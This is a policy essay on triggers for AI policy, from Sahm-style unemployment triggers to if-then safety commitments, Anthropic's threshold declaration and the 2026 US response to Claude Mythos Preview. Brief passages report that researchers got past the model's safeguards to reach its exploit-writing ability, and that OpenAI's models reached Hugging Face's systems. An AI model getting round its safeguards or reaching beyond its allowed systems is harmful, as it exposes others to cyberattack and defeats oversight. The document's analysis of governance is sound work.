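### Why national figures react late

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. A slowdown in hiring is even harder to see, because a graduate who cannot find a first job may stay at university or take a job in a shop, and would not count as unemployed in either case.

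Job gains in one sector can also hide losses in another. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, more than all the layoffs attributed to AI. But a marketing assistant can't easily become an electrician, and the construction work will end. AI has also yet to affect most workplaces, since only 25 percent of American establishments used it in late 2026.

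The business cycle may cause the longest delay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes an October 2026 review of several decades of automation by Goldman's Joseph Briggs. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, stayed stable while the economy grew, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Companies tend to reorganise when business is bad. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an additional 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers eventually. If those losses also come mainly in recessions, several years of stable employment would be poor evidence that AI does not displace workers. A government that waited for clear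 losses would discover them in a recession, when tax revenue is falling and unemployment offices are already busy.

Even after a layoff, it is hard to tell whether AI caused it. A company may blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales, or avoid mentioning AI because its staff would be angry. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI that does not replace them. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whom Lichtenberg quotes, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. Whether to count such a layoff as an effect of AI depends on the purpose of the count.

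### The Sahm rule

An automatic trigger removes the delay between seeing a problem and passing a law. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send money to households automatically at the start of a recession. Her trigger, now called the Sahm rule, uses the average unemployment rate of the latest three months, A(t). It compares this average with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months:

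S(t) = A(t) − min[A(t − 1), …, A(t − 12)].

Payments start when S reaches 0.5 percentage points. Suppose unemployment has been 4.0 percent for more than a year and then begins to rise.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Lowest average in previous 12 months | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.1% | 4.03% | 4.00% | 0.03 |
| February | 4.2% | 4.10% | 4.00% | 0.10 |
| March | 4.3% | 4.20% | 4.00% | 0.20 |
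| April | 4.5% | 4.33% | 4.00% | 0.33 |
| May | 4.6% | 4.47% | 4.00% | 0.47 |
| June | 4.8% | 4.63% | 4.00% | 0.63 |

The rule triggers on the June figure, which the government would publish in early July. Payments could start that month if officials already had the money, the legal authority and people's bank details. In April, the monthly rate was already half a point above its starting level, so averaging delays the trigger by two months, but it prevents one odd month from setting off payments.

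The rule can still give false alarms. It triggered in July 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3 percent, but no recession followed. Many of the additional unemployed were new workers, including immigrants, who had not yet found jobs. Sahm had proposed first-year payments of 0.7 percent of GDP, which would have cost about $200 billion.

### Would a general trigger notice AI?

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a half-point rise in the unemployment rate means about 850,000 more unemployed. Goldman's estimated loss of 11,000 jobs a month adds up to 132,000 a year, which would raise the rate by less than 0.1 points even if nobody affected found other work. If 400,000 workers in an occupation of 2 million lost their jobs within a year and stayed unemployed, it would be a disaster for the occupation but would raise the national rate by only 0.24 points. More than 40 percent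 of the occupation would have to lose their jobs before the rule triggered.

The rule can also miss large losses if they come slowly. It compares unemployment only with the previous 12 months, so a steady rise of 0.4 points a year would not trigger it. Briggs' 9 percent is about 15 million people, or 1.5 million a year if spread evenly over the decade he has spoken of. If half of them found new work and the other half stayed unemployed, the rate would rise by about 0.44 points a year, from 4.0 to 8.4 percent, without triggering the Sahm rule. Sahm designed it to detect recessions, which are abrupt, but Sarma and colleagues' case for waiting assumes that disruption is gradual.

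The existing American trigger for longer unemployment benefits can miss job losses in a single occupation for the same reason as the national rule. In states that use its broader version, it adds 13 weeks of benefits when unemployment averages at least 6.5 percent over three months and is at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the two previous years. Because of the second requirement, the trigger can switch off while unemployment is still high but has stopped rising.

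If job losses from AI cluster in recessions, as Briggs expects, a general trigger would start payments at about the right time but might end them too soon. Payments that stop when the economy recovers suit factory workers whose employers call them back, but most clerks whose jobs disappeared in 2001 or 2008 had no job to return to. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (October 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

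American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so a young graduate who hasn't found work cannot claim it. A trigger that raised or extended benefits would miss most of the people in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 19 percent gap, even if it worked perfectly.

### Triggers designed for AI

*Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, groups policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. Training grants and tax incentives to retain and retrain staff would make sense in almost any scenario. If disruption were moderate, governments might help displaced workers directly and tax the computing that AI uses. If it were fast, they might need new kinds of tax and national investment funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic presented these as ideas for study and did not endorse them all. The scheme follows the same logic as Sarma and colleagues' rule,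 but it does not specify which figures would show that a country had moved from one scenario to the next.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) came closer to a trigger. It proposed temporary help, such as larger unemployment benefits, cash payments and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. The help would start automatically when measures of displacement passed preset thresholds, and would end when conditions improved. Whether this would work depends on the measure chosen. A trigger based on national unemployment would miss whatever the Sahm rule misses. Both companies also sell AI and have an interest in policies that make its spread more acceptable.

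A trigger based on occupation and age would be much more sensitive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already uses ADP's data to track employment by age and exposure to AI. If a government had set a threshold of 10 percent for the gap among young workers, the gap would have passed it by July 2025, while national unemployment still shows no sign of a problem. Such a trigger would also produce more false alarms, because employment in small groups fluctuates and a weak graduate job market could set it off. The government would also depend on data from one company's customers unless it collected its own. These are good reasons to use an occupational trigger only to start a review or open a retraining scheme to the affected group, and to keep large automatic payments for a general recession.

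Better data would make occupational triggers more reliable. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report positions left unfilled because of AI, which layoff counts miss. New York's experience suggests that companies may not answer candidly. Since March 2025 the state's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a checkbox for automation as a reason, and early press reports found that no company had ticked it. A company may also not know whether AI was the reason, particularly for a job it never advertised. Reports of all hiring and departures by occupation and age would be more useful than a stated reason, because researchers could then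 make their own comparisons between firms.

Some measures don't require proof that AI was responsible for job losses. People without work need an income whatever the cause, so unemployment benefits don't depend on such proof. Retraining requires evidence that demand for the old occupation is unlikely to recover, but not evidence of why it fell. Only special help for workers displaced by AI, or a tax on the companies that displaced them, requires proof that AI was responsible. The United States tried a scheme of this kind for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade was responsible. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it has accepted no new groups since.

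## How is a trigger for safety measures written, and do triggers hold?

Sahm's rule for recession payments is easy to check because it ties a payment to a figure the government already publishes. No public figure measures dangerous AI capabilities, so whoever writes a safety trigger has to specify much more. A usable trigger has seven parts. The table shows them for an invented case in which a government wants to limit the release of models that can take over defended computer networks.

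| Part | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Takeovers of a simulated company network with working defences | Officials argue about which evidence counts |
| Threshold | Five successes in 20 attempts | Every result is worrying and none is decisive |
| Who measures | A government institute, with the model's safeguards switched off | The developer chooses the test |
| Who decides | The head of a named agency | Each office waits for another |
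| Action | Release only to verified users | The finding has no consequence |
| Deadline | 14 days after the result, and before general release | The measure arrives after the capability has spread |
| Condition for lifting | Expiry after 90 days unless a new test justifies renewal | A temporary restriction becomes permanent |

Even a precise threshold allows mistakes, because success in a test is partly luck. Suppose one model succeeds in 15 percent of attempts in the long run and another in 30 percent. If the threshold is five successes in 20 attempts, the weaker model would reach it about 17 percent of the time, and the stronger one would miss it about 24 percent of the time. With a threshold of 25 successes in 100 attempts, these error rates would fall to less than 1 percent and about 11 percent. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 attempts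 would cost only about $8,500.

### If-then commitments

The most developed triggers for AI are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His example is a model whose advice would give a person without relevant training a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer could offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

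People who disagree about when a dangerous AI capability will arrive can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who think it will arrive next year expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay only for testing. In 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended if-then commitments to politicians calling for "evidence-based" rules, because the commitments impose no restrictions until there is evidence of danger.

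The commitment works only if the test behind it is good. Evaluators can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build a real weapon, so they need substitutes. Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, as in the later Active Site trial, or sessions in which a human expert plays the part of the model to find out where novices most need help. Most evaluators in 2024 used much easier tests, such as exam questions. A model that fails these is almost certainly below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is above it.

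*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passes might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume that the danger may be real and act.

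For triggers, Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, could plausibly harm society, and would require difficult safeguards. He required a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage without those safeguards, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Easy safeguards don't need a trigger, because developers can adopt them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. Fraud doesn't qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

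Karnofsky offers a list of six trip-wire capabilities as a starting point. The first two are advising a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons and helping a state with moderate resources build far more damaging ones. The next two are greatly improving such a state's cyber operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. No detailed public study supports the damage estimates. Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the trip wire for software flaws, since the firms with access then disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before.

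### What companies did with their commitments

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks along these lines, and 16 companies had promised to write one. Anthropic and OpenAI tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided on the safeguards case by case. All three described circumstances in which they would pause.

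The frameworks had some effect, such as the precautionary biological safeguards of 2025. But companies can rewrite voluntary commitments, and have done so. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six capabilities, as a separate catastrophic risk in its framework.

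The most important revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training or release when it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from stricter measures it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, some with outside review, and public goals with target dates.

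Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Tests had also proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a single company might not be able to provide the strongest security without government help.

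The argument about rivals is serious, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's case for speed limits doesn't address it because their model has only one company. It also means that a voluntary trigger is worth little in a race, because a company has the best excuse to drop a burdensome safeguard when competitors are close behind, which is when the safeguard matters most. A promise with an exception for competition therefore protects the public mainly when the company is comfortably ahead.

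Dated goals are less ambitious, but outsiders can check them more easily. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal, set in February. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good at breaking its biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme together. It reported on 19 October 2026 that it had completed the goal on 6 October, although it judged its own success. Anthropic also archives goals that it has substantially changed, which makes it harder to drop one quietly.

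Anthropic has also redefined its thresholds. In 2025, its lower threshold for automated research was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a dramatic acceleration of progress was a separate, higher threshold. By July 2026, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI had to double the pace of progress. Refining a definition can be reasonable as measurement improves. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions between 3.0 and July, with a marked-up copy of the changes for each from 3.1 on. Readers can follow these changes, but a trigger that its author revises every month or two is a poor basis for anyone else's plans.

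### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

The clearest test of a company trigger so far concerns the pace of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic defines a doubling of that pace. To count as a doubling, the company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. It compares the current pace with the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed significantly to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

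In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access to the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

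METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR studied internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. With a range this wide, nobody can tell whether the true value is 1.97 or 2.03, so a sharp threshold makes the decision look more precise than it is.

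On 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned only one model.

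Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its public share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face heavy penalties, so securities law may have produced this evidence sooner than AI law would have. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale went ahead nine days later and raised more than $81 billion. It also describes a statement, led by Hendrycks's own organisation, in which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, criticised the risks Anthropic was taking.

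The policy's planned response is mostly monitoring and research. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, strengthen its security, and test systematically whether its models follow their intended aims. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it declared the threshold met.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company had already given up its commitment to pause unilaterally, so this is good evidence that company leaders can act on a warning without a binding rule. But a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop the company from using new models internally,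 which is where the danger from automated research begins.

### Has either of RAND's example triggers been met?

Sarma and colleagues give two example triggers: an AI system has completed a several-week software project on its own, and AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By December 2026, each had been met on some readings but not on others.

For the software trigger, a project of "multiple weeks" means at least 80 hours of work, assuming 40-hour weeks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey recorded a model in spring 2026 that could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80 percent success. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's data, estimated that this task length had been doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models. At that rate, it would be about 12 hours by December 2026 and 80 hours around September 2027. At METR's older estimate of seven months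 per doubling, it would not reach 80 hours until early 2029.

The answer changes if the model can be less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can complete tasks five times as long if it needs to succeed only half the time. The December figure would then be 62 hours, and by the usual curve relating success to task length, the model would complete about 45 percent of 80-hour tasks. Sarma and colleagues ask only that AI systems "demonstrate the capacity" to do such projects, which a single success could satisfy. The trigger has probably been met if one success is enough, but probably not if it requires 80 percent reliability.

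These estimates also do not define what counts as a project. Test tasks have clear goals and an automatic check at the end, while in a real project a customer may change the requirements halfway through. Sarma and colleagues do not specify whether thousands of AI agents working together count as one system.

The research trigger is even more ambiguous. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company is therefore well above 50 percent if the trigger is the share of code written by AI, but at about 12 percent if it is the share of changes made without human involvement. The company also reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, so a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence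 of faster research.

Another estimate uses METR's figures for Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40 percent, of current progress. The share would be 7 percent at the low end of METR's range and 52 percent at the high end.

Measuring the labour that AI saves gives a much higher figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a far greater increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power normally accounts for a third to a half of progress and grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

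Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much. Employees at Anthropic have informally reported a figure of about 12. If AI lets a researcher do ten days' work in one, it provides about nine-tenths of the labour the work would otherwise require.

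| Meaning of "automated" | Evidence in late 2026 | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code | Most production code at Google DeepMind | Yes |
| AI works without human steering or contribution | About 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind | No |
| AI causes the progress | About 40% at Anthropic, from METR's central estimates | Probably not |
| AI replaces labour | About 90% at Anthropic, from Cotra's estimate | Yes |
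| AI could replace all researchers | Not close, by Anthropic's assessment | No |

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, and the labour estimate depends heavily on the assumed square root. Her argument still shows why the choice of indicator affects timing. In the same model, tripling researchers' productivity would increase the overall pace by only 40 to 50 percent. A trigger based on productivity would therefore start a review much earlier than Anthropic's, which requires the overall pace to double.

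Direct tests support a more cautious view of full automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a new test by Epoch AI, and early results suggest that AI cannot do so yet. But Sarma and colleagues wanted these triggers only to make governments reconsider their assumptions, and the evidence already justifies that. An ambiguous definition of "automated" does little damage when the trigger leads to a review, but if it led to a ban on new models, both sides could spend months in court over the word's meaning.

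### How triggers fail, and what can be done

A test can become less reliable as AI improves. METR had to rethink its experiment on programmers' productivity when more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably made its estimate of AI's benefit too low. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. A government relying on this indicator alone would have had a less reliable warning just as programmers came to depend on AI.

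The remedy is to use several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, and to give skilled evaluators enough time to get a model's best performance, which may require different instructions, additional training and better tools. Evaluators should also use unpublished problems, because a model may have memorised the answers to published ones and appear more capable than it is. A *buffer* adds protection by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. A larger buffer reduces the chance of missing a danger but increases the number of false alarms.

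Developers have a conflict of interest when they measure their own models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

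Outside reviewers can correct such mistakes only if they see the evidence and can publish their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of a legitimate concern that the details could accelerate other developers' research. A government evaluator could read the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and publish a verdict without the company's permission. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but it would not depend on the company for access.

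Companies may also recognise only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic admitted in its November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. Tests of finished models reflect research that has already taken place, and this delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year did before.

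Anthropic's threshold addresses this by counting expected progress as well as observed progress. But METR could not publish the forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not specified which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Counting expected progress can justify early action, but it can also give a company more freedom to choose when to declare a threshold met. A developer could reduce this problem by giving its forecasts to an evaluator in advance, so that others could later check their accuracy.

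False alarms are unavoidable if triggers are sensitive enough to be useful. If a government checks an indicator every month and each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 21 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce that chance to about half a percent if the errors are independent, but would add a month's delay. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by about 22 percent in that month. The government could instead respond to the first alarm with a milder measure, such as closer testing, and wait for the second before restricting a release. An expiry date on the restriction would limit the damage if both alarms were false.

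A trigger also fails if nobody has the authority to act on it. Even if an evaluator establishes that a model is dangerous, officials may have no legal power to delay its release. IFP wants Congress to prepare for automated AI research by letting CAISI advise senior officials and AI companies directly. It also recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, more than seven times the present one. These changes would improve measurement and advice, but legislators would still have to decide who may give orders to companies.

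### What the new laws require

American states' AI laws have so far mainly produced evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and which safeguards they apply. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

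SB 53 therefore makes companies write triggers but lets them decide the content. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised from investors. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Weak commitments remain legal, and the fine gives companies a reason to commit to less.

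New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits are a more direct answer than publication to the problem of companies judging themselves, but 2028 is a long way off when capabilities double in months.

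Even New York's 72-hour deadline is better suited to investigation than to emergency response. The attacker who used AI agents against PaperCut software first broke in after less than four hours. A report filed at the deadline can help other organisations avoid the same weakness, but it would come too late for the first victims.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission act on a dangerous capability, but the law does not name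 a test result that would require it to act.

The triggers these laws do contain are mostly amounts of computing power and revenue. Officials can check both easily, and a developer can work out in advance whether it will be covered. But neither measures danger well. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that now needs 10^26 operations will need about 10^25 in two years. A fixed limit would then miss models just as capable as those it used to cover. Raising revenue limits or lowering computing limits every year would not fix this, because a small company or a university might build a dangerous specialised model cheaply. Computing power is better used to decide which developers to test than which models to restrict.

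In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend how to put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by having companies disclose what they do about risks and public bodies check their claims. The outcome depends on choices that California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want California to strengthen independent evaluation, obtain enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard the law as a first step, which is a fair description because verified evidence is useful only if someone acts on it, and SB 53 gives California no general power to stop a release.

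### Emergency powers

A dangerous incident could require a faster response than a legislature can provide. After OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argued that the incident exposed serious weaknesses in AI companies' security and in the rules that govern them. The legal research organisation LawAI afterwards called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, more information about how companies use AI internally, and a defined government response to be in place before the next major incident.

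Britain has begun to debate more forceful powers. A London think tank warned that the government lacked the authority to respond to an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure or an act of terrorism, according to TIME. The think tank wanted officials to have the power to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency. A proposed amendment described by TechRound would let the government order data centres to shut down. Operators would have to install shutdown systems, take part in exercises, and monitor and reduce the risk before restarting after an incident. They would get notice wherever possible and could challenge an order in the High Court.

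Exercises are an inexpensive way to reduce the lead time. A government that has never rehearsed a shutdown may discover during an attack that nobody knows which data centre runs the model, or that the same data centre supports a hospital. A British shutdown order could stop a model that runs only in Britain, but not one that runs abroad or an open-weight model that people have already copied. Ordering a company to restrict its model would often do less damage than switching off a whole data centre, if the company cooperates and still controls the model.

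The main danger of emergency powers is that a government may use them too readily or keep them too long. A lecture published by LawAI warns that AI crises could expand presidential power in the United States, because courts have tended to defer to presidents in emergencies since the Civil War. Legislators can reduce this risk by defining in advance what counts as an emergency, what officials may order, and when the order ends. A shutdown order might require evidence that a particular system is causing or about to cause serious harm, approval by a named minister, and a court hearing within days, and it could expire after a week unless Parliament renewed it. The government could still respond within hours but would have to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

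## What did the US government do when the cyber evidence arrived in 2026?

In spring 2026 the US government had to respond to a dangerous capability without an agreed trigger or emergency powers designed for AI. In March, Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators still described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex cyber operations alone. The table had no thresholds, and the government had not promised to act when an indicator changed. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could take over a simulated company network by itself, and restricted access to it through Project Glasswing.

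No federal rule restricted such a model either. On his first day in office, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI. The law firm CMS noted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that California's SB 53 did not prohibit Anthropic from releasing a model that posed catastrophic risks. CMS also thought Glasswing probably fell under the European AI Act's exemption for research and testing. Keeping the model off general sale was therefore Anthropic's own choice.

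### From drug-style approval to voluntary sharing

The government had made it harder for itself to learn about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By March the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the department use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, several agencies, including the government's testing centre, CAISI, worked around the ban to test how the model could help defenders.

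The first proposals for a rule came four weeks after the announcement. On 5 May Politico reported that the White House was circulating a 16-page draft order that included a review of the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that companies should release such models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, backed away from the idea. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, recounts this reversal and argues that drug regulation is a poor guide for regulating AI, because drugs are stable products while AI systems can behave differently in tests and in use. Drug-style approval would also have changed little in April, since Anthropic had already withheld the model. It would have had an effect later, when developers tried to prove that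 a model was safe, which no available test can do.

Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he had received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. An earlier version would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared a long review would delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. It also reported that OpenAI supported the draft and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who opposed it. The reported objections were about the burden of the rule, not what Mythos Preview could do.

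The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also rules out using this process as authority for mandatory licensing.

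Of the seven parts of a usable trigger, the order specifies a kind of indicator, a decision-maker and a time limit. It lets officials set the threshold, and crossing it has no consequence if the developer declines to take part. Because the order creates no restrictions, it also has no conditions for lifting them.

The order's defensive half was more concrete. Within 30 days, agencies had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. They also had to issue directives to protect federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

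CISA, the civilian cyberdefence agency, was responsible for much of this work. By then the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos Preview, and that companies were unsure whom to share threat information with. A trigger agreed in advance could have started the defensive work sooner, but would not have restored the staff needed to do it.

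### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, including some of the original Glasswing partners. General customers got Claude Fable 5, which had additional safeguards and passed risky requests to an older model.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

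The evidence for this step is still disputed. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too.

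Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so outsiders could not check either account.

The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but had never sent one so broad.

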